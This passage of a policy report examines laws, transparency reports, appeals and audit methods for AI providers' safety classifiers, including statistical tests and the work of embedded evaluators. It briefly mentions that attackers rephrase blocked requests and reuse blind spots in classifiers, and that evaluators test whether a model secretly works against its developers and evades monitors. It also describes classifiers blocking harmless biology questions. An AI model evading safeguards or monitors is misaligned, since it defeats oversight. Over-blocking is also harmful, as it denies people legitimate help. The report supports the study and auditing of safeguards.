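These duties clearly apply when ChatGPT searches the web, but it is less clear whether they apply when it answers a question about a toxin from its training alone. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have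 to include in its risk assessment. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can investigate related systems "where applicable". If the chat function counts as one, OpenAI will have to explain how it limits the risk that users plan violence with ChatGPT, and an auditor will have a reason to ask how well the classifiers work.

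The DSA's definition of content moderation may also exclude some classifier blocks. In the passage that Stanusch and colleagues quote, it covers measures against information "provided by recipients of the service", meaning the users. A user's question fits this definition, but an answer arguably doesn't, because OpenAI's own model wrote it. A block by an input classifier might therefore count as moderation while a block by an output classifier might not, although the user sees much the same thing in both cases.

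Article 17 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when a service restricts a user's content or closes an account because of that content. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke and whether the service used automated means. OpenAI's email to Real America's Voice, which named only "Election Interference", would probably not meet this requirement, but the DSA protects users in the EU and the network is American.

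Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. The DSA doesn't make clear whether search engines are hosting services, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't settle whether OpenAI must give its users reasons. ChatGPT does store conversations, which is an argument for treating it as a host however its search function is classified. Even then, outsiders might not see the reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that its public database collects statements of reasons only from online platforms, the hosting services that also spread users' content to the public, which a private chat doesn't do.

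### What the reports under the Act contain

The DSA also requires services to report on their moderation once a year, or twice a year for the largest services, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Under Article 15, a report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring services to publish a classifier's error rate.

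OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section with almost exactly that heading, but the section contains no error rate. It says that experts inside the company regularly review the work of the staff who judge violations. It also mentions a 42% improvement in "area under precision recall curve" for automated moderation of GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. This measure summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1. If the 42% is a relative gain, the score could have risen from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.30 to 0.43, and a reader can't tell which. The figure also comes from a test of the general moderation model and doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's biology monitor is wrong.

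The law lets OpenAI answer this way because it doesn't specify which measure of accuracy a company must use. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether a moderation system is accurate, and that the reports omit precision and recall. Davy thinks these measures are unlikely to appear in the basic reports but may emerge from closer scrutiny of the largest services, which now include ChatGPT.

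According to the 2024 report, OpenAI uses a specially trained version of its moderation endpoint to check GPTs and conversations that users share by link. The public endpoint's categories, including the five on violence, are therefore a reasonable guide to how OpenAI checks shared content, though not necessarily private conversations.

For 2025 OpenAI used the EU's new standard spreadsheets, which sort its moderation decisions by type of violation, method of detection and kind of restriction. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ChatGPT chat interface among the services covered, separately from search. It also explains some conventions that could mislead a reader:

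- OpenAI counts each action separately, so one piece of content can add two or more to the total.
- It records a warning as a suspension of the service, so the number of suspensions includes users who never lost access.
- It counts reports from users under the category the user chose, even if staff later decide that the content broke a different rule or none.

To find out how many Europeans OpenAI suspended for violence in 2025, a reader would first have to separate the suspensions from the warnings. The spreadsheets also count only the decisions made at the end of the process. They omit the number of flags that staff dismissed, which is needed to calculate the classifier's precision.

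Anthropic interprets the law's scope more narrowly. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. The overview mentions the company's classifiers for policy violations but presents much of Claude's protection as outside that scope. The report does include the blocking of illegal web addresses by the company's search provider. A count of blocked CBRN conversations may be missing because Anthropic doesn't think the DSA applies to them. Anthropic also avoids the stricter duties for now, since it put its number of EU users at "well below" 45 million in the six months to October 2025.

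### The AI Act and the right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act regulates models more directly, but mostly requires companies to inform regulators rather than the public. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test the models against attack and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists CBRN weapons among the risks to address, but not shootings or other violence by individuals.

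Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code describe their safeguards and test results in reports to the AI Office, part of the Commission. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office might therefore know how well a company's CBRN classifier performed in tests, while virologists blocked by the classifier do not. Stanusch and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't deal with content moderation, so it gives users no way to contest a block. The Act does give a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only when they are based on systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used in hiring but not chatbot safety classifiers.

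The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals more rights when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and, in most such cases, demand that a human review the decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company that assessed her had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh that objection against the person's right to the information.

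That ruling could help a user who loses an account. It would probably not help a user whose question is passed to a weaker model, because the effect is too small. Even for a ban, whether the ruling helps depends largely on how the company divides the work between people and software. According to OpenAI's 2024 report, staff usually judge the individual violations, while an automated system counts them, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated violations. OpenAI could argue that people made the decision, but the user could reply that nobody considered whether those violations together justified a ban.

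### State laws in the US and the position in Canada

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A company could satisfy the law by explaining that it uses classifiers against CBRN misuse and how it tests them. The law doesn't require it to publish the classifier's rules, its threshold or the number of users it blocks. Companies may remove passages from these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

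The law's definition of catastrophic risk largely excludes the kind of violence that OpenAI reviews. The definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. An attack like the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which had eight victims and a human attacker, would not qualify.

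New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Other bills concern who would check such claims. In its 2025 version, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, also in its 2025 version, would have set up a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither version would have required companies to publish classifier rules or error rates. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. How much such an audit reveals about a classifier depends on how specific the company's commitments are. An auditor can report a shortfall if the company's framework commits it to catching 95%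 of dangerous requests in a specified test and the classifier catches only 80%, but almost any working classifier would satisfy a commitment to "robust safeguards".

Canada's federal privacy law allows a company to share personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but doesn't require it to. OpenAI could therefore set its own standard for contacting the RCMP. A legal duty to report threats would make part of the criteria public, because Parliament would have to specify how serious and how likely the harm must be.

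| Law or proposal | Classifier criteria | Error rates | Enforcement counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | General description of moderation | Indicators of accuracy, with no set measure | Yes, for the functions covered | In force, with further duties for ChatGPT from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Description of safeguards, mainly for the regulator | Test results, mainly for the regulator | Serious incidents only, to the regulator | In force for general-purpose models |
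| GDPR | Explanation to a person affected by certain automated decisions | No | No | In force |
| California SB 53 | General safety policy | No | Serious incidents only, to the state | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | General safety policy | No | Serious incidents only, to the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 texts) | No | No | No | Not checked |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
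| Canadian proposals since February 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### What the companies count voluntarily

Both companies also publish worldwide figures on their own transparency pages. Neither page has a count for violence or for CBRN.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of child-safety reports and government requests for user data. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests for the content of conversations and 620 for other data, such as account details, up from 75 and 224 in the previous six months. In that earlier period, OpenAI also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. The page doesn't include how often OpenAI contacts the authorities on its own initiative, or how many users it flags, bans or reinstates.

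Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives its latest counts of bans, appeals and reversals, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives the counts from a year earlier.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 5.1 | 3.5 |
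| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2.9% | 10.6% |

Bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year. Most of the increase came in 2026, since Anthropic banned only 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase on the page. It also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries and for other breaches of its terms, so the increase may have little to do with dangerous content. The total of 11.4 million doesn't show how many of the banned accounts belonged to people asking about weapons.

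The success rate of appeals is the nearest thing to a published error rate, but it covers only people who appealed. Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes if the 96.5% who didn't appeal were all rightly banned, and about 1.2 million if their bans were wrong as often as those of people who did. The true number is probably in between, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but some will give up or never see the notice. Anthropic may also have wrongly rejected some appeals.

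The rise from 2.9% to 10.6% could mean that Anthropic banned people less carefully in 2026, or that it handled appeals more generously. For comparison with social media, Agence Europe reports that services in the EU overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years. The comparison is rough because many of those decisions concerned single posts, where a reviewer can see what is in dispute, while an account ban may depend on months of conversations.

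Anthropic could provide more detail on its bans, as it already does for its child abuse reports. It made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026 and attributes 12,614 of them to hash matching and 2,018 to a classifier that finds new material. A similar breakdown of bans, by policy and detection method, would show how many people lose their accounts over CBRN or violence.

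OpenAI's Community Safety Report, which Constantin says is due in early 2027, may fill part of this gap for violence. OpenAI hasn't said which figures it will include. The numbers of flags, human reviews, bans, referrals and successful appeals for the same six months would be most useful, because readers could then see how many cases staff dismiss at each step. The report is voluntary, so OpenAI can change a definition or drop an unflattering figure from the next edition. The DSA's standard templates make that harder, but they cover only users in the EU and weren't designed to count referrals to the police.

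### From a blocked message to an appeal

A user's options depend mostly on whether the provider has blocked a message or closed the account. After a fallback notice from Claude Fable 5, the user can edit the message and try again, or send feedback if the block seems unrelated to a restricted subject or keeps interrupting legitimate work. Anthropic doesn't promise to reply or to review the individual block, so reporting a mistake may help a virologist months later by improving the classifier, but it won't get Fable to answer today's question.

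People who use Claude through another company's product may learn less about why a response stopped. The developer's software receives a success code along with the reason for stopping, and the developer decides whether to show users that reason. Software that ignores it might display an empty answer.

The notices for an older model were vaguer. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* tells users that an error message means the filters found "patterns associated with" CBRN threats. It suggests rephrasing the question, explaining its purpose or continuing with Claude Sonnet 4, which had different safeguards. This advice may get an innocent user an answer sooner than a complaint would. But the user has to guess which words caused the block, and someone with bad intentions can follow the same advice.

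Anthropic charges for blocked requests in three categories: biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models. When a block comes halfway through an answer, the bill includes the text Claude has read. In an invented example, a doctor who pays by usage starts a conversation by uploading a long medical report, which costs 20 cents to read on Fable and 10 cents on Opus. If Fable's biology classifier wrongly blocks the request, the doctor pays for both readings, 30 cents in total, instead of the 10 cents it would have cost to choose Opus from the start. In longer conversations, Anthropic gives a credit because Opus can't reuse the text that Fable has already processed and stored. Its help page doesn't mention a refund for mistaken blocks.

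OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users of enforcement decisions with details and reasons, whereas Article 17 of the DSA requires reasons where it applies. Users can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI says it will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by submitting "manifestly unfounded" notices.

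One test suggests that messages to OpenAI can go unanswered. In September 2025 researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI replied to one report within two weeks and didn't identify which one it meant. The test didn't cover appeals against bans, which OpenAI may handle better.

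OpenAI and Anthropic both let users appeal bans. OpenAI's 2024 report says that a human agent reviews appeals against account closures, and OpenAI says the same process applies to enforcement over violence. At Anthropic, banned users log in to reach an appeal form, which goes to the Safeguards team. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual. Members of an organisation whose account is on hold can request a review from the same screen, but users must send an email to contest a warning.

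The Safeguards team also designs Anthropic's detection systems and enforces its rules. Its members know those systems best, but they may be slow to conclude that a rule they wrote is wrong. Neither company says whether appeals go to someone other than the person who made the original decision.

Users in the EU may also be able to take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, if the DSA's rules for online platforms apply to the service. OpenAI mentions this procedure in its cover letter, so it accepts that the procedure covers at least some of its services. The body's decisions aren't binding, but it can ask OpenAI to justify a ban.

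A user who learns that a provider has referred them to the police can dispute the ban that came with the referral, but no appeal can undo the referral itself. By then, officers may already have read the conversation and visited the user's home.

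## What an outside audit could verify

With enough access, an auditor could check most of what providers claim about how well their classifiers follow the rules, but the access needed depends on the claim. Anyone can test whether ChatGPT answers a particular question about a toxin, but only someone with OpenAI's internal records can check whether its reviewers agree on which users are dangerous. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, though mainly to assess the models themselves.

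### From an ordinary account to the records of human review

An auditor with an ordinary account can refute some of a provider's claims but confirm few. If the provider says that patients can now get their lab results explained, and the chatbot blocks half of 100 such questions, the claim is wrong. If it blocks none, the auditor knows only how the system treated those 100 questions that week.

A test account exempt from bans would let the auditor send prohibited requests. The provider would agree not to close the account, move it to an older model or report it to the police. The auditor could then check a claim such as "the classifier catches 95% of dangerous biology requests" separately for each subject and language. The account should be exempt only from penalties, because if it skipped the normal checks, the results wouldn't apply to other users. The auditor could also measure how much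 a user's history affects the answers by comparing a new account with one that has a record of worrying questions.

An auditor with the written rules could tell whether a block was a mistake. The testers who found Fable 5 refusing high-school biology in June 2026 couldn't tell whether Anthropic intended this, but someone with access to the classifier's constitution could have looked it up. The auditor could also check whether the provider's public summary matches the rules, and whether they exempt clinical care and teaching.

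With the provider's labelled test data, an auditor could recalculate the published recall and precision and ask independent experts to relabel a sample. Suppose 1,000 test items are labelled as prohibited and the classifier flags 950 of them, for a recall of 95%. If the experts find another 40 prohibited items among those labelled harmless, and the classifier missed all 40, recall falls to about 91%. The auditor could also check whether any test items appear in the training data, since a classifier may handle those better than new ones.

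With scores and thresholds, the auditor could confirm that a provider measured its recall and false-positive rate at the same setting. In Anthropic's first paper on its classifiers, for example, the best-known figures for security and for refusals came from different systems. The auditor could also find out why a chatbot blocks less than before by running the same questions through the old and new classifiers, each at both the old and new thresholds.

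Sampled logs, with users' names removed, are the first level that shows how the system treats real people. The auditor could estimate precision by having experts read a random sample of flagged exchanges. The auditor could also use the logs to test Anthropic's claim that its August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. This would mean running one month of real biology requests through both versions of the classifier and counting the remaining blocks separately for patients, students and virologists.

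Recall is harder to estimate from logs because missed exchanges are rare, but the classifier's scores help the auditor decide where to look. In an invented example, a million exchanges in a month score just below the threshold. Experts read a random 2,000 of these and find four that the rules prohibit. The classifier therefore missed about 2,000 prohibited exchanges in that range, although the true number could plausibly be from 550 to 5,100. This method would still overlook dangerous exchanges that the classifier scored as completely harmless.

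Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, since a description of a rare disease can identify a patient. In conversations about violence, removing names can also remove evidence the auditor needs. A reviewer may have taken a threat seriously because the user named a real school, and an auditor who sees only "[school]" can't judge whether that was reasonable.

Records of human review would show how many flags staff dismiss, how long they take and how often a second reviewer reaches the same decision. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when most flags are false alarms. If two reviewers each dismissed 95% of flags at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

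- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers agree on 93% of cases, κ is 0.025 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.26. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so their agreement is much weaker than the 93% figure makes it seem.

### How many conversations an auditor has to test

Some claims need surprisingly few tests. If a classifier's recall were exactly 95%, it would catch 59 randomly drawn prohibited items in a row with a probability of

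- 0.95⁵⁹ = about 4.8%

A classifier with recall below 95% has less than a 5% chance of catching all of 59 randomly chosen exchanges that it should flag. If a classifier does catch all 59, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%. The same reasoning applies to false positives, but these are so much rarer that the auditor needs about 100 times as many exchanges.

| Claim | Sample needed if the classifier makes no mistakes | Sample needed if it makes one |
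|---|---|---|
| Recall is at least 95% | 59 prohibited items | 93 |
| Recall is at least 99% | 299 prohibited items | 473 |
| The classifier blocks fewer than 0.05% of benign exchanges | About 6,000 benign exchanges | About 9,500 |

A classifier can satisfy a claim and still fail a test of this size. If it blocks 0.04% of benign exchanges, it has only about a 9% chance of blocking none in a sample of 6,000. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good can end up confirming a false claim.

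Each result also applies only to the collection the auditor sampled. The benign exchanges can come from last month's traffic, but the 59 prohibited items have to come from a set that experts wrote.

To find out whether a classifier treats groups alike, the auditor needs a large enough sample from each group. If it blocked 10% of harmless medical questions in English and 20% in Greek, the auditor would need about 200 questions in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting smaller differences would take far more questions. All of these tests cost little compared with developing a classifier, and the main expense is paying experts to decide which items the rules prohibit.

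### Attackers and updates

Attackers search for gaps rather than choosing requests at random. If a classifier has a blind spot that covers 1% of prohibited requests, there is a 55% chance that none of the 59 test items falls into it, but an attacker can keep trying until something works and then reuse it. The figure for benign exchanges contains no information about attackers. An auditor would therefore also need skilled red-teamers, and would have to report how many hours they spent and how much they knew about the system.

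The auditor also has to confirm that the tested classifier is the one customers use, which wasn't the case in Anthropic's public challenge in 2025. One check is to compute a fingerprint of the tested classifier's files and settings, including the threshold and any exemptions, and compare it with a fingerprint computed on the machines that serve customers.

As a second check, the auditor could take exchanges that the live system scored the day before and run them through the tested copy. The scores should match, apart from tiny rounding differences. The auditor could also send test questions from ordinary accounts that the provider can't link to the audit, which would reveal whether the provider had prepared a special version for it.

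Even an audit that finds a perfect match can soon be out of date. An audit of Fable 5's biology classifier in July 2026 would have been out of date within weeks, because the classifier was revised in August. For a while after that revision, the version in service depended on which company's cloud a customer used. A provider could record the classifier's version with every decision, and an audit report could state which versions it covers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says that new ways round safeguards affect its evaluations. Such a discovery could make an audit obsolete even if the provider had changed nothing.

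### What outsiders have assessed so far

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the classifier for biological content turned off. The results show what the model knows and what it refuses by itself, which helps in judging how much depends on the classifier, but they don't measure how well the classifier works.

SecureBio's BioTIER test is close to what an auditor of classifiers would need. It consists of 542 prompts that experts divided into those a chatbot should refuse and those it should answer. The later GPT-5.5 version answered harmless prompts about as often as GPT-5.4 but refused fewer of the harmful ones. SecureBio drew no conclusion about GPT-5.5 in normal use, because the GPT-5.4 result included the safety classifiers. An auditor could measure the classifier's effect by testing the same model with the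 classifier on and with it off.

SecureBio also found that the model sometimes declined a task but still gave part of the solution, so an auditor who only counts refusals would overestimate the protection they provide. Three of SecureBio's specialists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the two versions, but the organisation didn't systematically test resistance to jailbreaks.

Outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 saw only the evidence Anthropic had made public. They agreed with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. But they criticised the company for disclosing no independent assessment of this risk, even though it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to assess other risks. They also noted that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. An independent assessment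 would have improved the evidence about the model's abilities, but would not by itself have tested the classifiers that keep the public from using those abilities.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that the institute conducts "extensive safeguard evaluations" and presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a certain use. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for these evaluations. That paper argues that clear problem statements have sped up progress elsewhere in machine learning and could do the same for safeguards. "Robust safeguards" is too vague for an auditor to test, so a problem statement for a classifier would need to specify who the attacker is, how much time they have and which answers count as a failure.

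Governments may not publish everything they learn. techUK (2024), a trade association, said that AISI would keep its methods secret to prevent manipulation and publish selected results, but would not certify systems as safe or unsafe. The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Anthropic has worked with both bodies on testing its classifiers. A company can fix a weakness that a government tester reports in confidence, but a virologist whose questions the classifier blocks won't learn from that report how often the classifier is wrong.

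### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss much of what matters, because many risks also depend on a company's procedures and controls. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do such work, but the argument applies well to classifiers. Evaluators can't learn from the model alone how a company sets a threshold or decides whether to call the police.

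Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing model safeguards among the tasks, so the work could include the CBRN classifiers. It also says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

Accenture's independence is questionable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. The two companies also do other business. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained to use Claude. On the day Anthropic presented Accenture as an evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have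 no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet this condition. It might still find faults, but reporting them could damage a valuable partnership.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of outside evaluator at Anthropic. SecureBio, at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Evaluators at the middle level see more and don't need permission to publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the only one at the highest level. In October six of its staff received office space, company computers and access to internal tools comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can demand redactions in certain narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

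METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Some critics still doubt its independence. According to The Straits Times, they include David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who points to METR's ties with Anthropic's investors and staff.

The most important limit on an audit of classifiers is that Anthropic's staff may not share customer data with METR. If that includes users' conversations, even METR, the evaluator with the most access, can't check how many of a random sample of flagged exchanges were harmless. It could still examine the rules, the test data and the thresholds. Time is another constraint. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that six people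 "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, including whether a model might secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI's monitors would notice. They do not test whether the biology monitor blocks harmless questions from students or whether staff overlook dangerous users.

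Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. A similar condition would seriously hinder an audit of police referrals, because the reasons for a decision may exist only in the memories of the people who made it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives outside auditors a more general role. Trump and the heads or senior executives of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the clause, under which each company is to work with an independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The accord doesn't name violence by users, but it names biosecurity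 and chemical threats among the subjects of these controls, so it seems to cover CBRN classifiers.

The words "as intended" let the company set the standard. A classifier that blocks almost all biology operates as intended if the company meant it to. The clause also doesn't specify what the auditor may see, who pays, or whether anyone outside the company can read the result. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A separate clause has the auditor report to a committee of the company's board, so the board would learn of a high error rate but users might not.

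### Checking rules that have to stay secret

Confidential review could solve part of the secrecy problem. Auditors would read the detailed CBRN rules and labelled examples on the provider's own computers. The dangerous material would stay there, and the auditors would publish the error rates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything that bears on safety, and lets them share their evidence and conclusions.

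METR has already worked this way on another subject. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, which included five passages that the public couldn't read. METR tries to indicate which conclusions depend on evidence that isn't public. An auditor of classifiers could likewise tell readers which results they have to take on trust.

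That trust can become a problem when a company redacts a lot. In November METR published a redacted analysis of how quickly Anthropic was developing its models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. A classifier audit should need fewer redactions, because numbers such as "12 mistakes in 400 blocks" contain no technical information. Two auditors could also label the same secret sample independently and publish how often they agreed.

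To check some rules, auditors may need a government security clearance, which allows them to read classified information. Anthropic's nuclear classifier is the obvious example. Requiring clearance reduces the risk of a leak but limits the choice of auditors. Many people with the right clearance and expertise have worked for the government, and some may be too close to the agency that helped build the classifier.

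Every additional person or organisation that holds the secrets gives attackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. AISI is also still improving its security, and in October it published an update on changes to its systems for dangerous-capability tests and on the work that remained. These risks are a reason to keep the rules and examples on the provider's computers during an audit, even though this gives the provider more control over what the auditor sees.

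### Protection for independent testers

Auditors whom a company invites can negotiate access, but a university researcher who tests a classifier without an invitation risks a ban or a lawsuit. A provider could promise not to ban or sue researchers who meet published conditions. Testers might have to register in advance, avoid other people's data, keep dangerous answers secure and report serious weaknesses privately before publishing. Many software companies make similar promises to people who look for security flaws.

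If a chatbot's classifier can distinguish testers' registered accounts, the provider can treat them better than everyone else's. It would be safer to withhold the list of testers from the detection system and the first reviewers, and have staff check it only before banning an account or calling the police. Someone planning an attack might register as a tester for cover, so registration should require an institution to vouch for the tester, and staff should still act if a tester goes beyond the agreed tests.

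A company's promise to protect testers binds only that company. It wouldn't protect a tester from prosecution if an answer contained material that is illegal to possess, or from legal action by another company whose product uses the same model. Broader protection would require a law that defines good-faith testing. Legislators would have to decide whether that law covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, since a successful test can leave a dangerous answer on the tester's computer.

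### Questions an audit can't settle

An audit can establish whether a provider applies its stated rules, how often it makes mistakes and whether it treats similar users alike, but not where the line between allowed and prohibited content should be. An auditor might find that Fable 5 blocks 90% of virologists' harmless requests, and that a narrower rule would reduce this to 30% but let through two more dangerous answers a year. Whether the narrower rule is better depends on how much harm those two answers could do and how much the lost research is worth. Virologists, biosecurity experts and the public may weigh these differently even if they all accept the auditor's figures.

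Unequal treatment can also be deliberate. If toxicologists get blocked far more often than historians, the auditor can measure the gap and confirm that the rules cause it, but somebody else has to decide whether it is fair.

It is even harder to establish whether a ban or referral prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what the user would have done otherwise. In principle, a provider could ban half of its most worrying users at random and compare the two groups, but no responsible company would do this, because it would leave people it considered dangerous on the service. If one in 1,000 of these users would carry out an attack if not banned, and a ban halved that risk, the provider would need about 47,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

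An auditor could instead compare users whom the company banned with similar users whom it didn't. But reviewers presumably ban the people who worry them most, so the banned group might commit more violence even if every ban made violence less likely. The auditor would also have to find out what thousands of people did after they left the service, which a chatbot company normally can't know.
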